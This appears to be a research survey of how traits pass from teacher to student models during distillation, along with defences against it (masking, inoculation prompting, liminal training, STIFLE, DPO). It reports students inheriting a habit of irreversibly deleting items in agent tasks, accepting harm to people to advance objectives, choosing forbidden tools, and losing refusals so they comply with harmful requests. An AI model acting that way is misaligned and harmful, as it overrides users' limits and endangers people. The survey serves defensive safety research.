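Later work on small image classifiers addresses training over many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no task. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and was trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

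Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's updates pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the updates were almost at right angles to that direction. When the researchers removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the spare outputs just as well. A tiny but persistent bias was therefore enough to teach the student to recognize digits. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extended the mathematics to a teacher that takes many training steps and found that the guarantee no longer holds exactly, but part of the student's update still points in the right direction.

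### What carries the signal

The theorem doesn't identify which features of a list of numbers produce the effect. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that it comes from entangled tokens. A model must distinguish tens of thousands of tokens using only a few thousand activations, so raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" a little more often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to write "owl".

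A test that needed no training supported this. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. When a GPT-4.1 nano teacher avoided tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate of owl transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens therefore seem to carry some of the signal, but not all.

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without the entangled tokens. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens, and found that masking these tokens weakened the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives an idea of how few there are. It measured how much each token's probability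 depended on the teacher's bias, and found that five tokens per text accounted for about 70% of the total.

Blank and colleagues tried to explain what the student learns from these tokens. Their answer is a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's activations. If $h(s, x)$ stands for the activations on prompt $x$ with system prompt $s$, the teacher's vector is the average difference

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{owl}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

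Adding a vector representing a preference to the teacher model's activations, instead of instructing it to have that preference, still let its number lists pass the preference on to the student. Keeping the instruction but removing the vector almost stopped the transfer. Fine-tuning also gave the student a similar vector of its own. Cancelling that vector removed more than half of the new behaviour, but the rest remains unexplained.

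This account helps predict which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer those animals, and none of the four preferences passed to a student. On this account, transfer between models is rare because two models can represent owls with different activations, so the side effects on numbers differ. Blank and colleagues argue that entangled tokens can't be the full explanation, because a student that had simply become more likely to write "cat" should also name the cat as its *least* favourite animal, and it never does. However, a reader who repeated the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano found that the student named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, compared with practically never before training.

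The two explanations are partly compatible, since the one based on tokens covers where the signal is in the data and the one based on a steering vector covers its effect on the student. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) describes how they could connect. A teacher that loves owls is only slightly more likely to produce each list of numbers, but fine-tuning adds up thousands of small pushes in the same direction. If this is right, ordinary data could also push a model towards a trait by accident.

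The answer may also differ between models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher started a list with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers, or their match with the prompts, must matter more in those models.

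### How easily the effect disappears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student may express a trait learned from its teacher only under the system prompt used during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked the student for its favourite animal under different system prompts. The table shows how often the student mentioned the wolf.

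| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student's answer hardly depended on its training data when the prompt was mismatched. When Nief and colleagues also switched off the student's fine-tuning at only the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

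This is only partly reassuring, because a company may well deploy a student with the system prompt it used in training, and the trait would then appear. A tester who used a different prompt would miss it.

The effect also depends on the student's training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full training. Tang and colleagues did, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect is also reliable in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't publicly known, so it is too early to dismiss subliminal learning as an artifact of LoRA.

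### Different starting points

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They counted the runs in which a biased teacher's student preferred the target animal more than any control student did. The last column shows the typical gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
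| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues had suggested, but a shared starting point makes it far stronger. Many of the large effects between different Pythia models came only after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

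On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities, gives different results. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in a separate comparison of small models, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Much of this may be ordinary imitation. The text mentioned no bears, but the student could still learn from the probability that the teacher gave to "bear" at each position, which a developer who checks only the text would miss. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

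### An agent that learned to delete

Most studies of how traits pass from teacher to student test only harmless ones, such as a favourite animal. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit that could do damage in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "clean". The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

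The student then received ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible like archiving it. It had up to eight turns and could investigate before acting. Its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Episodes that ended in irreversible destruction |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.4% |
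| Student of a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

The fairest comparison is with the control student at 11.2%, because it learned from plans in the same terse style. The style therefore can't explain the difference of about 23 percentage points.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In a simpler test, where models only stated a plan, students from three training runs chose destruction first 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The evidence for transfer between model families is weak, because when the researchers trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, two of three runs were above Qwen's baseline and one was well below it.

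A better filter didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model look for any hint of destructive intent, and it found one bad plan in 1,200, but students trained on the rest were at least as destructive on average. One possible reason is that the filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the choice of surviving tasks may have carried information that no single plan contained. This can't fully explain the result, because the habit also passed between larger Qwen models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

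Students still almost always complied when a task explicitly prohibited destruction. When the researchers trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, its students did not learn the rule, although that teacher's bias toward deletion was also weaker.

Nief and colleagues had found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model family that Dang and colleagues used. A model that doesn't take over its teacher's animal preferences may therefore still take over other traits.

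### How much weakened safety reaches the student

Konig and colleagues measured the transfer of weakened refusals, which are more directly relevant to jailbreaks. Their teachers were Llama and Qwen models with refusal suppressed to varying degrees. Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000, and a copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

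$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's attack success rate} - \text{control student's}}{\text{weakened teacher's attack success rate} - \text{original teacher's}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the weakening reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The attack success rates below come from 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

| Strength of the change | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | $\tau$ for Llama | $\tau$ for Qwen |
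|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) \approx 0.61$. Its student complied with most harmful requests after training only on answers to harmless ones. Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing. Konig and colleagues suggest this is because Llama's original safety training was stronger, but they tested only two models and can't separate this explanation from other differences between them.

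Some of this transfer may not have been subliminal. The filter removed garbled answers but left in any that sounded more compliant, so a reader might have noticed a difference in tone. The strongest change also garbled 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs. The experiment had no control with a random change to the activations, so some of the damage may come from training on the output of any disturbed model.

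### Losing refusals to a normal teacher

The control students in this experiment, which had no faulty teacher, had attack success rates only 1 and 2 percentage points above those of the models they copied. With 100 requests, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. But each control student was trained to imitate itself, so its behavior was unlikely to change much.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at the tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text around each request, increased this willingness. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, since a student trained only on helpful answers repeatedly practices starting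 to comply and never practices refusing.

Adding safety examples to a student's training can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's responses, which was meant to help them resist jailbreaks in many languages, made them easier to jailbreak. The study attributes this to borderline examples, weaknesses that the students copied from the teacher and amplified, and forgetting of earlier training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage and made two models safer than before, though some loss of reasoning ability remained.

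Students of reasoning models are often trained mostly on mathematics and code. Zhou and colleagues tested three students distilled from DeepSeek, and found that two often complied with plain harmful requests while one almost never did. They tested only the finished students, so their results don't show whether distillation made each student less likely to refuse, or by how much. A student that starts from a base model without refusal training will learn to refuse only if its training text includes refusals.

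Outsiders who distil a closed model get only its outputs. The safety classifiers, the monitoring and the power to close accounts stay with the developer, so the student model can answer requests that the original service would have blocked. Any safeguards it has must come from its own training or from whoever deploys it.

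## Keeping unwanted behaviour out of a distilled student

A developer can act against an unwanted trait before, during or after distillation. Most measures require some knowledge of the trait, which limits their usefulness, because a developer who knew what was wrong with a teacher could fix it or choose another. Faults that nobody has thought to look for are the hardest to keep out of the student.

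| When | Measure | What the developer has to know about the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test the teacher | Enough to choose a test that reveals it |
| Before training | Choose a student with another base model | Nothing |
| Before training | Filter the teacher's answers | What the trait looks like in text |
| Before training | Have another model rewrite the answers | Nothing |
| During training | Leave divergence tokens out of the loss | Enough to find or build a second teacher without it |
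| During training | Name the trait in the training prompt | Roughly what it is |
| During training | Remove a steering vector | Usually a prompt that brings it out |
| During training | Hold the student close to its original behaviour at first | Nothing |
| Afterwards | Look for a change shared by several students (STIFLE) | Nothing to find it, but its identity to decide how much to remove |
| Afterwards | Train for safety | Nothing for general safety data, its identity for targeted data |
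| Afterwards | Compare with a student of a clean teacher | Enough to choose a test |

### Two teachers with opposite dispositions

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) tested several of these measures on the same students, using ordinary training data. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B by applying a form of latent adversarial training to 22 short scenarios in which an agent has to choose between its objective and avoiding harm. One version learned to accept the harm and the other to avoid it.

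In ManagerBench, a public test of this disposition, a model must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%.

Tang and Yen then gave the teachers 16,364 ordinary science questions. They kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer to each from every teacher. The resulting training sets contained no harmful requests or refusals and differed only in which teacher wrote the answers.

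The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, so two of the three came from other model families. All three got better at the kind of question they had trained on. They also moved towards their teacher's disposition. The table shows how often the two students that Tang and Yen studied most closely avoided harm:

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
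|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The gap between the students of the two altered teachers was 27.7 percentage points for Qwen and 23.5 for Granite. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The effect is therefore reliable for these pairs, but its size varies by as much as 9 points by chance.

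The effect was much weaker with another teacher. Tang and Yen trained Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in the same two directions, and its two versions avoided harm in 21.2% and 48.0% of the scenarios, a difference nearly as large as Qwen's. Their Granite students scored 30.3% and 30.7%, and their Ministral students 10.4% and 16.4%. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Because Granite picked up a lot from Qwen and almost nothing from Mistral, a developer can't assume that a student that picks up little from one teacher will pick up little from another.

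The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation. Averaged over three runs, Qwen students avoided harm 28.4% of the time when the harm-accepting teacher scored them and 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. For Granite students, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. Filtering the teacher's text could not have prevented this, because the students wrote all the text.

### Choosing the teacher, the student and the data

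The harm-accepting teacher would have passed many safety audits. It complied with 5.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 4.5% for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its general ability was also about the same. Only a test of the conflict between objectives and human safety revealed that it accepted harm. An audit made up mainly of harmful requests is therefore inadequate for a teacher whose students will act as agents.

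If a developer already suspects a trait, a steering vector can help estimate the risk that it will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the more a vector changed the model's preferences, the more strongly the trait passed to students (a correlation of 0.75). The peacock vector worked well, but students had not acquired the preference after two passes through the training data, though they had after ten. A student that shows no sign of a trait after a short training run may therefore still acquire it in a longer one.

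Developers can choose a student whose base model is different from the teacher's without knowing which trait they need to keep out. This works fairly well when the training data is number lists, whose patterns mean little to a different model. When Blank and colleagues added steering vectors to OLMo, it got worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written under the corresponding traits. But in the imprinting study, Granite picked up the disposition from a Qwen teacher. Compared with number lists, worked solutions in English probably contain more habits that any language model can pick up. Using a different base model is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort if a suitable one exists, but it can't replace the other checks.

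Filtering did no better in this study, where the disposition passed even though every answer was correct and on an unrelated subject. Using less data may not help much either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) saw animal preferences pass to students through at most 1,024 solutions to school mathematics problems. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

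Changing the source of the data is more promising. Tang and Yen found that replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's made students more harm-avoiding without significantly changing their accuracy. This helps only developers who have a cleaner teacher of similar ability.

### Rewriting the answers

Having another model paraphrase the teacher's answers should change the wording but keep the content. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models, before distillation, paraphrase the answers of all the Qwen3-32B teachers. They then trained every student on each model's paraphrases. In all nine combinations of student and paraphraser, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often than the student of the harm-accepting one.

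Rewriting also introduced new shifts. The Qwen student became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation when Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite rewrote them. The rewriter is in effect a second teacher, so a developer who uses one has another model to audit. The rewriter's own level of harm avoidance poorly predicts its effect on the student, since Granite avoided harm in only 24.1% of the scenarios but still made the student much more harm-avoiding.

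The disposition may have survived because the rewriters kept many of the words that revealed it. Tang and Yen looked at words at divergence tokens, the positions where the two altered teachers would have continued differently. After Qwen rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of these words were still at such positions.

### Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss

Tang and Yen found the divergence tokens by giving both altered teachers the same answer up to each position and recording each teacher's most probable next token. A position qualified if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the answer's actual next token and the other teacher predicted a different one. About 2% of positions qualified.

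A list of suspicious words would not have found the divergence tokens, because the most frequent ones were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, none related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's. The word "hold" showed the opposite pattern.

Tang and Yen masked these positions, leaving them out of the loss as Rathi and Radford had done with medical words. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen positions:

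| Student | Positions masked | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| | Random | 31.0% | 58.1% | 27.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| | Random | 27.5% | 53.6% | 26.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

Masking reduced the gap for both students and had no significant effect on their accuracy. But the gap treats both dispositions alike, and a developer mainly wants to remove the harmful one. For Qwen, nearly all of the reduction came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher, which lost some of its caution. The student of the harm-accepting teacher improved by only 0.7 points. The original teacher's student avoided harm 45.6% of the time, so masking recovered about 5% of the loss:

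$$\frac{31.7-31.0}{45.6-31.0} \approx 5\%.$$

For Granite, the same calculation gives about 53%. The Qwen result also lies within the range of gaps that Tang and Yen got from different random seeds without masking, whereas Granite's 9.5-point gap is clearly below it. Masking had suppressed most of the transfer in earlier experiments with number lists, so ordinary answers apparently carry the disposition in more places than number lists do.

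The method also needs a second teacher for comparison. Tang and Yen built one with the opposite disposition, which they could do only because they knew which trait they were looking for. A developer who doesn't know the trait might instead compare the teacher with an earlier version of itself and mask every disagreement, but this would probably also mask some of the useful things the newer version had learned.

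### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting keeps the teacher's answers but changes the instruction before them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then test the model without that prompt.

In their simplest example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and they wanted the model to learn only the capitals. They trained GPT-4.1 on these answers with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

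A likely explanation is that training changes a model most where it gives the text a low probability. Suppose the model would normally give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01. The loss on that word is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish in general. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training does little to change when the model speaks Spanish. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns those.

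The separation is sometimes less complete. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% of the time without that request.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on three datasets that make models broadly malicious when used for fine-tuning. These contained insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and statements of odd tastes in art and music. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the malice in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. The method may therefore help a developer who has only a vague suspicion about what is wrong. However, the prompt has to mention the trait, since similar prompts that left it out did not work.

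The evidence on distillation is thinner. For subliminal learning, Tan and colleagues report only "signs of life" in their main text.

One problem is that the prompt has to bring out the trait before training starts. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on data that rewarded playful, brief answers. Asking for brevity during training left the finished model with almost none of the brevity and nearly all of the playfulness. In some cases, though, asking too strongly pushed the trait below its original level. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by contrast, found that its prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits at all, possibly because the model refused to comply. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". A well-behaved student may therefore be hardest to inoculate against the traits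 that are most important to keep out.

Some prompts may also still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against broad misalignment, but could still get broadly misaligned answers by giving it a different system prompt about writing code. Nief and colleagues later found something similar without inoculation, when students showed a preference for wolves mostly under the system prompt used in their training. If strangers can prompt a model freely, inoculation could turn a constant fault into one that a jailbreak can trigger. Developers should at least test inoculated students with the training prompt and several variations on it.

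### Removing a steering vector

Removing a trait's steering vector from the teacher's activations nearly stopped the trait from passing to the student through number lists. This method suits a fault that is already known, because computing the vector requires a prompt that brings out the trait.

Blank and colleagues also corrected the finished student, which removed more than half of the new behaviour. They took the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's on the training prompts, with neutral instructions for both. Let $\hat v$ be this difference scaled to length 1, $h$ the student's activations at some point and $h_0$ the original model's. The corrected activations are

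$$h' = h - \big[(h-h_0)\cdot \hat v\big]\,\hat v.$$

With $\hat v = (1,0)$, $h = (3,2)$ and $h_0 = (1,1)$, the correction gives $(1,2)$, which restores the component along $\hat v$ to its value in $h_0$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

A developer can compute $\hat v$ for the student without naming the trait. But the average change from fine-tuning will normally include what the developer wanted the student to learn. The number lists in this experiment teach the student nothing useful, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much useful ability the correction would remove after real distillation.

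The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may also matter. Blank and colleagues found that preferences passed to students trained with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the update for each parameter separately. Students trained with plain gradient descent learned to predict the training data about as well but didn't take over the preference, apparently because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Other researchers did get transfer with a tuned version of plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Changing the optimiser is easy to try, but with such mixed evidence it would be unwise to depend on it.

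### Liminal training

Liminal training, which Yanagisawa and colleagues propose, discourages the student from moving far from its original behaviour early in training. It adds a KL divergence to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p),$$

where $p_0$ is the student's original distribution over next tokens and $p$ its current one. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. In a run of three passes, it is 0.5 at the end of the second. The developer doesn't have to know anything about the trait.

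Yanagisawa and colleagues tested liminal training on five models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The students learned from mathematics solutions written by teachers that had a preference for a particular animal. Ordinary training raised the students' probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for liminal training. The effect was largest in Gemma-3-4B, where the increase was 13.3 points with ordinary training and 4.1 with liminal training. Scores on the mathematics test improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, though Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. Liminal training was more consistent than rewording the training prompts or freezing some of the model's layers.

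In another experiment, the teacher solved the problems in French. A student trained the ordinary way then answered 74.6% of unrelated English questions in French, while a student given liminal training did so for 5.5%, the same rate as before training. Liminal training raised the mathematics score from 29.3% to 51.8%, and ordinary training raised it to 59.1%. The penalty worked much better when applied only during the first pass (56.4% on mathematics and 7.3% of answers in French) than when applied only during the last (42.0% and 39.1%).

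Kitkana and Arora got a much worse result with their digit classifier, where the unwanted trait is the ability to recognise digits. Liminal training lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The student learned more slowly while the penalty was strong, then caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the small part of each update that points towards the trait did prevent the transfer, but that requires knowing the trait.

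The two results could both be right, since one comes from a tiny image classifier and the other from language models. But the language-model study does not rule out the same problem. Its main figures are averages over the whole of training, so a method that only delayed a trait would lower them even if the student eventually acquired the trait in full. A developer should therefore measure the final student, preferably after longer training than the three passes in these experiments. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment but could not do so reliably, so they have no evidence on whether the method stops it.

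### STIFLE

Liminal training doesn't require knowledge of the trait, so Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) overstate when they write in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that all earlier defences do. But a developer who uses liminal training still doesn't find out what the trait was. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), tries to identify it.

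The idea is that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while each task draws on different skills. The developer has one teacher produce $m$ datasets on different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the parameters from dataset $j$. The method computes the mean change and the scatter matrix, which records how much the changes vary around the mean:

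$$\bar\Delta = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top.$$

The estimated trait direction is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length 1. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree.

Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions, one for the trait and one for a capability:

| | Trait | Capability |
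|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Dataset 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Dataset 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The mean update, $(1,4)$, points mostly towards the capability, so averaging alone would not reveal the trait. The two columns vary independently, which means that $S$ has the variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

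$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}100\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate now points almost exactly along the trait. To use it on a student with update $\Delta$, the developer subtracts a multiple of the update's component in the estimated direction $\hat u$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

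With $\alpha = 1$, the update from dataset 2 changes from $(1.1, 2)$ to about $(-0.02, 1.99)$, which removes the trait and leaves the capability nearly intact. A real update has far more than two numbers, but the calculation only requires solving a system of $m$ equations.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using teachers with a preference for a particular animal. They used ten tasks, including number lists, lists of colours and names, computer code, mathematics and news summaries. For each student, they computed the direction from the other nine tasks. In the cases they plotted, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference and left performance on the task about the same. They did not measure performance on the code task.

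Much larger values of $\alpha$ reverse and magnify the trait component, which helped to identify the trait. At values of about 5 to 8, the model mentioned the animal even in response to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" A developer could notice this without already suspecting a preference for animals. At still larger values, the model wrote nonsense.

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction if three assumptions hold:

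- The trait appears in every update, and much more consistently than any capability.
- The strength of the trait doesn't rise and fall with any capability across the datasets.
- The parts of the updates specific to single tasks cancel out on average.

If the trait coefficients in the example had been 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, they would have risen exactly in step with the capability. $S$ would then have no inverse, and the method could not separate the trait from the capability. The proof also requires at least two more datasets than there are shared capability directions, which could be many for a general-purpose model.

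The experiments easily satisfied the consistency assumption because the same system prompt induced the trait in every task. Egan and colleagues argue that an inconsistent trait is less dangerous, since the student won't reliably inherit it. That seems doubtful, because a habit of deleting files matters only in tasks with files, and a hidden backdoor may activate only after a trigger phrase. They list conditional traits as future work.

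STIFLE also always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no fault, and a constant but harmless writing style might look much like a trait. Egan and colleagues therefore describe it as a screening method whose results a person interprets. They tested it only on animal preferences, in one model with one kind of fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether it would find something like the harm-accepting disposition.

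### Safety training and the right comparison

If an unwanted trait reaches the student anyway, the developer can try to train it away. Tang and Yen did this with students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teachers. They compared supervised fine-tuning on safety data with two forms of direct preference optimization (DPO). One used general safety comparisons and the other used comparisons that resembled the ManagerBench scenarios. The table shows how often the students avoided harm:

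| Student | Later training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| | Supervised | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| | General DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% |
| | Targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% |
| | Supervised | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| | General DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| | Targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% |

Supervised safety training nearly eliminated harm avoidance, lowered accuracy by 13 to 27 points and raised compliance with HarmBench requests to at least 60% in every student. A developer who added this step as a routine precaution without testing the result would have shipped a much more dangerous model.

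Preference optimization worked much better, although it never fully removed the difference between the teachers' students. For Granite, the student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up well above where the original teacher's student had started, so the remaining difference may be tolerable. The corresponding Qwen student did not reach that level. General DPO also reduced compliance with harmful requests, which targeted DPO did not significantly change. However, general DPO made Granite more cautious when nobody was at risk and only property was at stake. In those scenarios, the student of the harm-accepting teacher took the practical option 75% of the time, down from 93%. With targeted DPO, it did so 85% of the time.

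A developer who compares the student only with the model before distillation can miss the problem. Granite avoided harm in 24.1% of scenarios before distillation and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, so it looked slightly safer. The student of the original teacher avoided harm in 44.7%, and only this comparison showed how much less safe the harm-accepting teacher had made its student. The best control is therefore a second student, trained in the same way on a clean teacher's answers to the same questions.

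A student can change by chance even if it learns from a teacher without the unwanted behaviour. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences for animals rose and fell during training on neutral data, especially for animals that the model already favoured. To detect a small effect, a developer should therefore train several students of each kind with different random seeds.

Tests should also cover more than one way of acting. Tang and Yen used PropensityBench, which puts an agent under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool. When the tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding one. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, and some students called tools much more often than others, which makes their rates hard to compare.

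### Using distillation to remove a capability

Distillation can pass faults on to a student, but it can also help a developer remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the ability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the ability is much harder to restore in a new student distilled from the unlearned model.

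Their clearest experiment used models with 100 million parameters. They trained one on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on both languages. It behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but it relearned Korean quickly when they fine-tuned it. A randomly initialised student trained to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can restore a lost ability.

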